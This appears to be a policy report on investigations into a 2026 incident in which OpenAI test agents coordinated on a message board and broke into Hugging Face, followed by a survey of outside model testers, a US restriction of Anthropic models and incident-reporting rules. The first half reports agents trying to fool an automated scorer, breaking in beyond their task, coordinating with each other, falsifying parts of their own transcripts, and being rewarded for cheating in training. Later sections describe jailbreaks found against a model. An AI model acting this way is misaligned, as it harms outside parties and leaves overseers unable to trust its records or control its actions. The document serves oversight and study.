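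According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents worked out how to generate correct answers to their test within hours of setting up the board. They held back because they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any answer obtained by the wrong method. They broke into Hugging Face to look for clues about how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early accounts had described the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers.

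As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI was not running that check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks. Much of the attack was therefore an attempt to get around a check that wasn't running.

The evidence for this motive is good but not conclusive. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol examine 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 were looking for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. The original explanation was incomplete rather than wrong. The difference matters for prevention because a developer that thinks its agents wanted answers will restrict access to the answers, while agents that want to know how their work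 is graded may target almost any system that could reveal this.

The agents also cooperated more than anyone had intended. One of them started the board to ask for help with a task it had concluded was impossible. A second agent with the same task and a much larger budget took over its notes and began handing out work. While active, the second agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Some agents ruined their own chances of passing to run risky experiments for the others. The investigators believe the group achieved things no single agent of similar ability could have, although it never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period they studied.

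Agents often acknowledged in their chain of thought that Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part. A third blocked a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering, even though it had found the Hugging Face passwords and built the first working attack. A search found between three and six agents that thought of warning a human, but none did.

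The two reports support each other on the question that OpenAI had added. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be broken into by the intended method. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to appear there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents with more time to reason were more likely to join the board. The test almost certainly contributed, but these figures can't separate the effect of an impossible task from the effect of working on it for days.

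### How the conclusions changed

The investigators would have known far less if they had stopped after the two days originally planned.

| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board entries | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80, later about 285 | About 150,000; all 1.2 million arrived late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
| 5 and 6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | A better account of the agents' reasoning, but unclear how sophisticated their cooperation was |
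| 15 and 16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | The history of the joint projects, and the discovery that agents had altered some transcripts |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the steps in the break-in. During the second visit, Wijk and colleagues tested how much this selection had missed. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, found that 15 concerned the attack, and looked in their transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for messages that the search failed to match, the transcripts probably contained about 30% of the relevant activity.

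The investigators had asked for broader data on 3 August. OpenAI replied that assembling it would take too long, and the investigators agreed to go ahead with a warning about the gaps. After the sampling had measured those gaps, OpenAI offered a fuller set containing every ExploitGym run of either model from 7 to 13 July whose transcript mentioned the message board. The investigators then drew another 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and six more to an agent in the set or a script it had left running. They could not trace the remaining one.

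This was probably the best decision in the investigation. A developer can sincerely promise that it has handed over everything relevant and still be wrong, as happened with OpenAI's first selection. Of 100 messages, 99 were traced to agents in the set, which gives a 95% interval of about 95% to 99.8% for the true share. The set covers a smaller share of activity, a bit over 90%, because some transcripts have gaps or end early.

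The test cannot detect agents that attacked Hugging Face without using the board, because both the sample and the transcripts came from the board. The investigators also found agents communicating through other channels, though these seem to have carried little of the traffic. So 700 is best read as the number of board users who joined the attack.

On the third visit, the investigators also corrected some mistakes. They had thought a name that appeared all over the board referred to a phase of a project, but learned that it belonged to the agent assigning the work. An earlier search for deception had missed the altered transcripts.

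### What the limits weaken

OpenAI chose the date range for the transcripts, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all of them date from 7 July or later, which weakens the account of how the cooperation began. The investigators could describe the agent that started the main board in July, but could not tell whether it was repeating something learned in training. In the one transcript they saw from before OpenAI wiped the earlier board on 6 July, an agent discovers other agents already exchanging messages. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases. This might explain a good deal, but they could not pursue it because it fell outside the agreed topics. The limit on topics also meant they could not say whether the attack was an isolated failure.

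They also couldn't run the main model. OpenAI had shut it down, encrypted it and restricted access, and told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was an understandable precaution after the model had broken into another company, but it ruled out re-running the incident. The investigators therefore couldn't separate the effects of impossible tasks, large budgets, messages from other agents and a mistaken belief about the scorer, which all occurred together in July. Their explanation of the attack is a plausible reading of the transcripts, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how often the model would do this again or whether it would go further.

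The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, which mostly weakens their negative findings. They could ask for data, but OpenAI's staff extracted it. They noticed no sign that anyone had removed material from the transcripts, and OpenAI assured them that nobody had, but they could not check this directly. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained extensive control of its systems, so agents could in principle have changed the board before it was copied. Wijk and colleagues consider this unlikely because they never saw an agent succeed in deleting a message.

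Direct access might have filled a gap in the investigators' chronology. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. The attack had therefore lost much of its strength more than a day before Hugging Face cut it off. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but they don't know what it was. They might well have found the answer in OpenAI's system logs.

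OpenAI's right to redact affects readers more than the investigators, who saw the original transcripts. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI limited the published version to 30 quotations and allowed paraphrases of some others. It also removed details of the agents' budgets and of how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators say that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But readers can do little to check the investigators' understanding that this was an ordinary research model, not one built to misbehave or one whose refusals had been removed.

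In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, an agent falsified part of the record of its own actions. The falsifications that the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents said they were trying to fool the scorer, not people. These falsifications still weaken the conclusion that agents rarely tried to deceive humans, because skilful ones would be the hardest to find. They cast less doubt on the main account of events, because the message board provides a second record of many of the same events. The investigators also argue that if agents had managed large falsifications, some medium-sized ones would probably have turned up too.

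OpenAI, however, says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. The two accounts may be compatible if OpenAI means that the agents' preparations remained visible, as the investigators also found. Taken literally, though, they conflict on whether a developer can trust its own transcripts, one of the most important questions this incident raised.

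Finally, the investigators delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. It made ordinary mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change under a harmless-looking description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy of Sol, asked to review the summary, replied that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents had approved the change.

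This casts most doubt on the findings about motive, ethics and deception, because they depend on interpretation. Simple counts of messages are more reliable, but the figure of 700 attackers also came from one of Sol's searches. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying and admit they might not have noticed if it had. A different company's model could have checked a sample of its judgements. This would not have removed every shared bias, but the check would not have involved a model assessing copies of itself.

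### Two reports on the same day

The two reports overlap less than their shared publication date suggests.

| | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 26 June to 13 July, mostly from 7 July | April to late July |
| Agents' reasoning and cooperation | In detail | In outline |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | In outline | In technical detail |
| Attack on OpenAI's own systems | Excluded | Covered |
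| Origins of the behaviour in training | Excluded | Covered |
| OpenAI's response and remedies | Excluded | Covered |

OpenAI's account of training fills the most important gap. The company reviewed millions of past runs and found that cheating had become more common over the training that contributed to the main model, as had attempts to probe and exploit the surrounding systems and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents. One agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original found a way to copy it, and the training process rewarded the result. Repeated often enough, such rewards would teach a model to get around the rules.

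This explanation is convincing, and somewhat more credible because it is unflattering to OpenAI. Some of OpenAI's other claims are more favorable to the company. It says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but OpenAI had the benefit of hindsight, as it did with its automatic review system. It also says that, in preliminary tests, the instructions and software it uses in its products reduced attacks on outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. No outsider had confirmed either claim when OpenAI published them.

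Neither report is an independent check on the other. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their scope. OpenAI read their drafts, asked for changes and used their work in its own report. The reports agree to within minutes on when the agents first obtained data from Hugging Face's servers and first ran commands there, but Wijk and colleagues took some of the technical details from the two companies' timelines. The reports also differ in small ways. OpenAI says that an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while the investigators mention two. OpenAI also still describes the agents as looking for solutions and does not mention the scorer as the main reason for the attack.

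### The dispute over scope

Critics objected that three people were too few for an incident of this size, and that the scope left out some of the most alarming parts. Agents had taken control of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, and no outsider investigated that for the public. Some thought the investigators should have withdrawn, or protested loudly, once they saw that agents had been cooperating before the period open to full study. Others objected to the word "independent" because OpenAI decided whom to invite, what they could see and what they could print, and could refuse to invite them next time. On this view, OpenAI got credit for openness without submitting to real scrutiny, and only compulsory investigations would change that.

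Wijk and colleagues had anticipated part of this in a footnote. METR depends on good working relationships with developers, and a developer that suffers for letting investigators in may not invite any after the next serious incident. Wijk and colleagues stand by their substantive conclusions but say this concern influenced their judgement while they drafted, edited and negotiated redactions. They praise OpenAI for answering questions openly and supplying more data when asked, and call the exercise an excellent precedent.

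The worry about deterrence is reasonable, since OpenAI had no obligation to admit the investigators. The published findings don't look like a whitewash, as OpenAI is unlikely to have welcomed the finding that its agents had attacked another company to evade a check it wasn't running. But according to the footnote, OpenAI's comments led to changes in emphasis and tone as well as corrections. This matters because the investigators had a reason to be accommodating. The counts and chronology are probably more trustworthy than the praise.

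The critics' strongest objection is to the choice of questions. More people and more time would have produced a better account of the agents, but would not have explained why staff let the test continue on 27 June or resumed it on 7 July. The public has only OpenAI's word on those decisions, which are also where a developer has the most to lose by answering frankly. But refusing the invitation would have told the public no more about them, and it would have left OpenAI's account of the motive unchallenged.

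METR announced an investigation of Anthropic on 9 September. It could check Claude's review of 9.2 million transcripts in Anthropic's search for further break-ins. Random sampling would be less decisive there than it was at OpenAI, because investigators would be looking for a handful of rare events that Claude may have missed. Even if they read 3,000 of those transcripts and found no break-ins, up to about 9,000 missed cases could remain among the rest. They could learn more by giving Claude altered versions of the known break-ins, mixed with harmless runs, and counting how many it recognised.

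## Which bodies outside the developer can test a model?

Nearly every outside tester needs the developer's permission. METR and Redwood Research, for example, gained access to OpenAI because OpenAI invited them. The main exception is the EU AI Office, which can legally demand access to some models but depends heavily on outside experts to test them.

| Body | Resources | What it tests | Access to unreleased models | Power to demand access | Freedom to publish |
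|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Over 100 technical staff; about £66 million a year | Cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse, autonomous systems | By voluntary agreement; partly interrupted in autumn 2026 | None | Publishes many results, but staff sign strict non-disclosure agreements |
| CAISI | Less than a third of UK AISI's staff; about $15 million in 2026 | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; foreign models | By voluntary agreement with five US companies | None | Reportedly stopped in June 2026 |
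| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, in all roles | Cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Developers are reluctant | Yes, for models on the EU market | Must protect trade secrets |
| METR | Non-profit; takes no payment from developers | Autonomy and the behaviour of agents | By invitation | None | Yes, though OpenAI could redact its July findings |
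| Irregular | Private company | Cyber | By agreement with developers | None | Publishes some results |
| Apollo Research | Private company | Deception and sabotage by models | By agreement with developers | None | Publishes some results |

The British staff and budget figures come from a Bloomberg column in Mint, and the list of risks comes from *AI Security Institute*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Lloyd, 2025). Mint puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at about $15 million. Both can be right, because Congress appropriated $10 million and CAISI also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a government technology fund. At $1.33 to the pound, UK AISI's budget is about $88 million, almost six times the larger CAISI figure and almost nine times the smaller.

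The private evaluators tend to specialise. SecureBio, a US non-profit, evaluates biological risks, much as Irregular evaluates hacking. None of them can do anything if a developer stops inviting them, and some have developers as customers. Mint's column mentions doubts about METR's independence without explaining them. METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing fees, but it still needs developers' goodwill.

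### The United Kingdom: skill without power

UK AISI can test a new model quickly when it has access. *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (Jarvis, 2026), a letter from two ministers to company leaders, cited the institute's tests of Mythos about a week after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026. Many of the institute's technical staff came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Transformer, the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This comparison may be unfair to CAISI, since developers' documents don't fully record what government testers found.

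The institute also has some influence inside government. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre on advice to businesses. But it cannot make a company hand over a model, delay a release or fix a flaw. In April 2026 the AI minister described the institute's role as building an evidence base to inform government decisions (Narayan 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*).

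In a House of Lords debate on 16 June, the minister said UK AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A peer replied that the institute had found ways around the safeguards, including some that could yield instructions for producing dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. He asked for a legal power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister said sector regulators were best placed to deal with the risks.

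One argument for leaving the institute without powers is that a company may well show more to a tester that cannot fine it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, says developers are reluctant to give the EU AI Office access because it is a regulator. But without such powers, the institute depends on a company that can stop cooperating at any time, or whose own government can ask it to stop. A British law giving the institute real authority, as Mint's columnist wants, would be hard to enforce against an unreleased model on a server in California.

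UK AISI's accountability to Parliament is also imperfect. In September the chair of the Commons business committee complained that a July request to meet the institute had still not been confirmed after almost two months (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The delay may have been an administrative failure, and the institute had its own incident to investigate that summer. But outsiders who cannot see the models have to rely on the institute's word, so it matters that somebody can question its staff.

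### The interruption of British access

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners in Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use Mythos to find flaws in their own software. UK AISI had not tested the model. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, says that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests and that similar US organisations did get access. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that UK AISI could test Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had also restricted that model to selected US organisations.

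The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that it did not have the model. According to The Indian Express, he wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access. De Zoete added that the institute still tested some of the world's most capable models before release, including GPT-6 Astra.

A possible explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Politico cited two unnamed people, one of them a senior administration official (CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). An unnamed British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).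 The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and the US official said it was meant to ensure that American systems were secure before partners received the models (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*).

Anthropic's launch announcement for Mythos 5.1 fits this account. Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek article about the Politico report, quotes the company as saying that it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners. Anthropic had therefore publicly linked the government to decisions about foreign access three weeks before the report, but it did not say that the government had told it to exclude UK AISI. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts two refusals by Anthropic within a month,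 but the other reports name only Mythos 5.1.

The US official also said that reviewing each new model first had always been the policy. If that is true, UK AISI was still able to test Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra before their launches. The US may have finished reviewing those models early enough for UK AISI to test them too, or nobody may have enforced the policy strictly before.

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) say in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days. This period runs from Politico's report to 11 October, when the press first reported its return. If the interruption began with the launch of Mythos 5.1, it lasted at least 40 days.

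In the announcement, Narayan did not list all the models, and the only one he named came from Google, which the reported request did not mention. Ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, so they did not have to say exactly what it had regained. Narayan's comments do not establish whether UK AISI received Mythos 5.1. He was confident that it would be able to test the latest models, but said that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

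The gap would have mattered more if Mythos 5.1 had been involved in a serious incident that September, because UK AISI could have re-run the event only with Mythos 5. The results would have been a rough guide at best to Mythos 5.1's behavior.

### The United States: expertise without a voice

In principle, CAISI has the better legal position, because the main developers are American companies and CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which controls exports. In May 2026 it had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and updated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)). Transformer describes CAISI's staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, formerly led alignment research on OpenAI's models.

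However, no company or federal agency has to act on what CAISI finds. The White House removed CAISI's new director in April, four days after he started. In May the Commerce Department took a page about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI off its website without explanation. Transformer reports, without giving a source, that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. The administration may have had reasons to keep particular findings secret, but if the report is correct, CAISI can confirm a dangerous capability to other officials but not to the public or to a victim.

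Congress has considered raising CAISI's budget to $20 million and writing its role into law. Stable funding would help CAISI keep its staff, but $20 million is still less than a quarter of UK AISI's budget. The funding also wouldn't give CAISI a say in decisions.

No law obliges a developer to submit a model for testing, but the US government can restrict who receives the model, so a developer that refuses may lose part of its market. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access up to 30 days before release. S&P Global (2026) reports that a congressman asked how officials could make the next developer come forward. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, replied that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

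The scheme may have become less voluntary in practice. CNBC, citing two unnamed sources, reported that the companies now need government approval for their lists of trusted partners, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The White House maintains that participation is voluntary. The review will cover only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). It will exclude open-weight models, which anyone can test after release.

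### The restriction of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US restriction of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026 is the clearest example of a government acting on a suspected dangerous capability. Fable 5 is a general-use version of Mythos 5 with safeguards against hacking and other misuse. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, and three days later both models were offline everywhere. Much of what the public knows about the decision comes from anonymous sources. Times in the table are US Eastern.

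| Date | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5, and UK AISI announces that it has found a jailbreak | Both, publicly |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the Treasury secretary about another jailbreak | Two unnamed people familiar with Amazon |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models | An unnamed source at Anthropic |
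| 12 June, 5:21 pm | A Commerce Department letter bars foreign nationals from the models | Anthropic; Bloomberg obtained a copy |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Both models are offline | Anthropic, with the time from press reports |
| 16 June | Talks between the two sides stall | Fortune, without naming a source |
| 26 June | Selected partners regain Mythos 5 | Five US senators |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls | Anthropic and the Commerce secretary |

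#### What prompted it

Amazon's researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards while testing the model and told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, then mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy reportedly told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, has said only that governments often ask its advice on security.

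Later accounts all point to Amazon as the trigger, though an early report by SiliconANGLE (2026) suggested it was UK AISI's work. That was a reasonable guess, since the institute had published its findings on launch day.

The jailbreak may have triggered the restriction without being its only cause. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released. Officials were reportedly unhappy that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111 with access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecoms company they suspected of links to China. The administration was already in dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. This background could explain why officials acted quickly on the security concern, but it doesn't show that the concern was a pretext.

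#### What tests existed

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards. None of them had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that gets around the safeguards across a wide range of tasks.

UK AISI had come fairly close to a universal jailbreak. Xander Davies, who leads its red team (the staff who attack a model's safeguards to find weaknesses), wrote that his team needed only a few hours to make the model give malicious answers to single questions. After two more days of dedicated testing, the jailbreak sometimes worked for several steps of an attack that used tools. He called this "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's statement is still accurate, but it is more reassuring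 than his.

The Amazon finding was apparently much narrower. Anthropic said it consisted essentially of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which Anthropic said other public models, such as GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion to it. She pointed out that defenders need models to answer such questions. She is an outside expert, but she got the report from Anthropic. Security specialists also argued in an open letter that other models had comparable abilities (iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*).

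Officials disagreed, saying that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. One told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as a national security threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Mythos 5 may well have been more capable than its rivals, but officials still had to show that the jailbreak gave ordinary users of Fable 5 access to those extra capabilities.

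Testers could have settled much of this fairly simply by giving the same code to Fable 5 with the jailbreak, to Mythos 5 and to several public models, then comparing the flaws each one found. They would also have needed code with harder flaws, because a real difference between the models might not show if they all found the easy ones. Anthropic says it made part of this comparison. A prepared institute could probably have repeated it within a day or two, but no government has published such a comparison.

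#### Who decided

Howard Lutnick, the Commerce secretary, signed the letter, which required a licence before any foreign national could use the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The letter didn't formally order a shutdown, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. A legal researcher quoted by Herrera and Nolan thought the letter's legal basis was weak, because Congress had not designed these controls for software that people use over the internet.

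Accounts conflict on whether the decision was based on a technical evaluation. Kessler told Congress in July that it was based on "our evaluation of the risks", not a phone call. When a congresswoman asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. Transformer says CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline but had little influence on the outcome. It attributes the outcome to a struggle between presidential advisers and business leaders.

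Both accounts could be true. CAISI may have tested Fable 5 before launch and reported its results, and senior officials may then have acted on Amazon's report without asking CAISI to check it. The letter followed Jassy's call by about a day, which suggests something like this. Kessler gave his account publicly and under questioning, which counts in its favor, but he had an obvious interest in defending the decision and described no results. He also confirmed that no other departments had formally reviewed it.

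#### What ended it

Anthropic (2026) says that, with the government's help, it trained a new classifier, which recognises the technique in Amazon's report and passes blocked requests to an older model. Anthropic still maintained that the technique had allowed only routine defensive work. 9to5Google reports that CAISI researchers called the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong", which suggests that CAISI had a larger role at the end than at the beginning.

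The company also agreed to cooperate more closely with the government (MeriTalk), including on a protocol for AI security (DW). According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that his department had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced the end of the controls on 30 June, 18 days after they began, and users regained access the next day.

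The restriction ended with a repair and a political agreement, but the factual dispute remained unresolved. Outsiders still cannot tell whether the government prevented a serious danger or withdrew a widely used product over a minor flaw. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* of 3 August 2026, five U.S. senators asked the administration which officials evaluate models, how it distinguishes an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability, and whether independent experts could take part.

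OpenAI faced a milder version of this. In late June the White House asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners, according to one unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The senators' letter confirms that OpenAI limited access after discussions with the administration. Officials made the request before release, and no jailbreak was publicly known.

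### The EU AI Office: power without many testers

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from a developer. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can request access through the model's programming interface or by "further appropriate technical means", including source code.

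The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. No British institute has comparable powers. The Commission's powers follow a published procedure, unlike the June letter from the US Commerce Department.

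This procedure takes time because the Commission has to consult a board of member states before an evaluation, state its reasons and give the developer a deadline. The developer could also dispute what access is appropriate. For example, the Act does not explicitly mention a version of the model without refusal training, though "technical means" could be read to include one. The office is therefore better suited to a thorough investigation over several months than to the first week after an incident.

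The law also probably does not cover some of the models that matter most. It applies to models placed on the EU market and largely exempts research and testing before then. OpenAI never meant to release the main model in the July attack, and Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to organisations in the United States. The Commission could ask OpenAI or Anthropic about related models on sale in Europe, but it might not be able to demand access to these two.

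The AI Office also has limited staff. The Commission said in 2025 that the office had more than 125 people, but that includes lawyers, policy officials and staff who promote European AI. That year the Commission also offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help with testing, covering subjects such as cyber attacks, loss of control, and chemical and biological weapons. Article 92 allows the Commission to appoint independent experts, so the office doesn't need a large laboratory of its own. The office can probably run standard tests and supervise contractors. It would struggle to carry out a demanding cyber evaluation alone within days, and the best experts to hire may already work for the developer under investigation.

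### The international network and China

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar institutes in ten other countries, including France and Japan. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU launched a network of such bodies, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare testing methods and run joint exercises, such as giving the same agent tasks in several languages to see whether their teams get the same results.

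This work could make evidence from one institute more useful to another after an incident. But the network has no investigators of its own and cannot demand a model or a transcript, so it has no established role in confirming incidents. In September it could not have made up for UK AISI's lack of access to Mythos 5.1, because its other non-US members had no access either. The agreement between UK AISI and CAISI to share research and testing is probably more useful in an emergency, although the American side still decides what to share.

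China is not a member. It has capable testers, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has published risk assessments of Chinese and foreign models. In 2025 several Chinese institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association to represent the country in such work abroad. The government can require a security assessment before a company offers a generative AI service to the public, though these assessments have focused largely on content. The government therefore has more legal power over its developers than Britain has over any developer, but outsiders know little about how well Chinese bodies could investigate an autonomous attack.

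After an incident involving an American model, Chinese testers can use only what is publicly available, and often they can't access even that. Anthropic was already blocking users in countries that the US regards as adversaries before the June restriction. Testers outside China can more easily examine Chinese models, because many of the leading ones have open weights. CAISI's duties include evaluating foreign models, and it can test any it can download without the developer's permission.

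### Where confirmation depends on one body

When an incident happens inside a developer and involves an unreleased model and no outside victim, any investigation depends on the developer alone, because no law clearly entitles outsiders to the transcripts or the model. An outside victim has its own records, as Hugging Face did in July, but these may not identify the model. If OpenAI had denied involvement, the Australian government would have found it very hard to show which model had entered its Medicare portal.

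When a model is available only to organisations in the United States, only the developer, CAISI and the American organisations the developer admits can test it. CAISI is then the only government institute that can confirm a dangerous capability. This was the situation with Mythos 5.1 in September. The arrangement was fragile because a foreign government worried about the model would have depended on an agency that reportedly could not publish its results.

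Even fewer bodies can test a model after an incident involving nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, because some of the tests require security clearance. Britain and the United States both have people with that clearance. If UK AISI does not have the model, confirming the most sensitive findings probably depends on the US government.

If the developer of a model sold in Europe refuses to cooperate, the EU AI Office is the only one of these bodies that can require it to. The others could test the public version, but they would lack the version without safeguards and the developer's records. The office has had this power for only a few months, so it is still unclear how well it would use it.

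A publicly available model is much easier to check. Amazon, UK AISI and Anthropic all found or reviewed weaknesses in Fable 5 within days, and many security companies could have done the same. With an open-weight model, outsiders can also remove the safeguards. No single body controls the evidence about what a publicly available model can do, although outsiders still need the operator's logs to prove what happened in a particular incident.

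## What must be reported, to whom and how fast?

California officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the July attack to the state, although OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into another company. Three states have laws on such reports, but only California's was in force at the time. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027 and define a reportable incident in the same words, so a repeat of the attack would raise the same doubt about whether it had to be reported. The EU's rules are broader, and OpenAI notified the EU authorities.

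### Four sets of rules

The state laws are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). They apply to frontier developers, which train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines and lists what a report should contain.

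| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 | Yes, since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident" | The same | The same | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
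| Start of the clock | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | The developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
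| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Required content | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model | The same | The same | Under the Code: dates, harm, chain of events, the model and its role, and the response so far |
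| Follow-up | Optional | Optional | Optional | Under the Code: regular updates and a final report with the root cause |
| What the recipient may do | Pass the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies | Pass it to other government bodies and write further reporting rules | Much the same as California | Demand documents, test the model, restrict it and impose fines |

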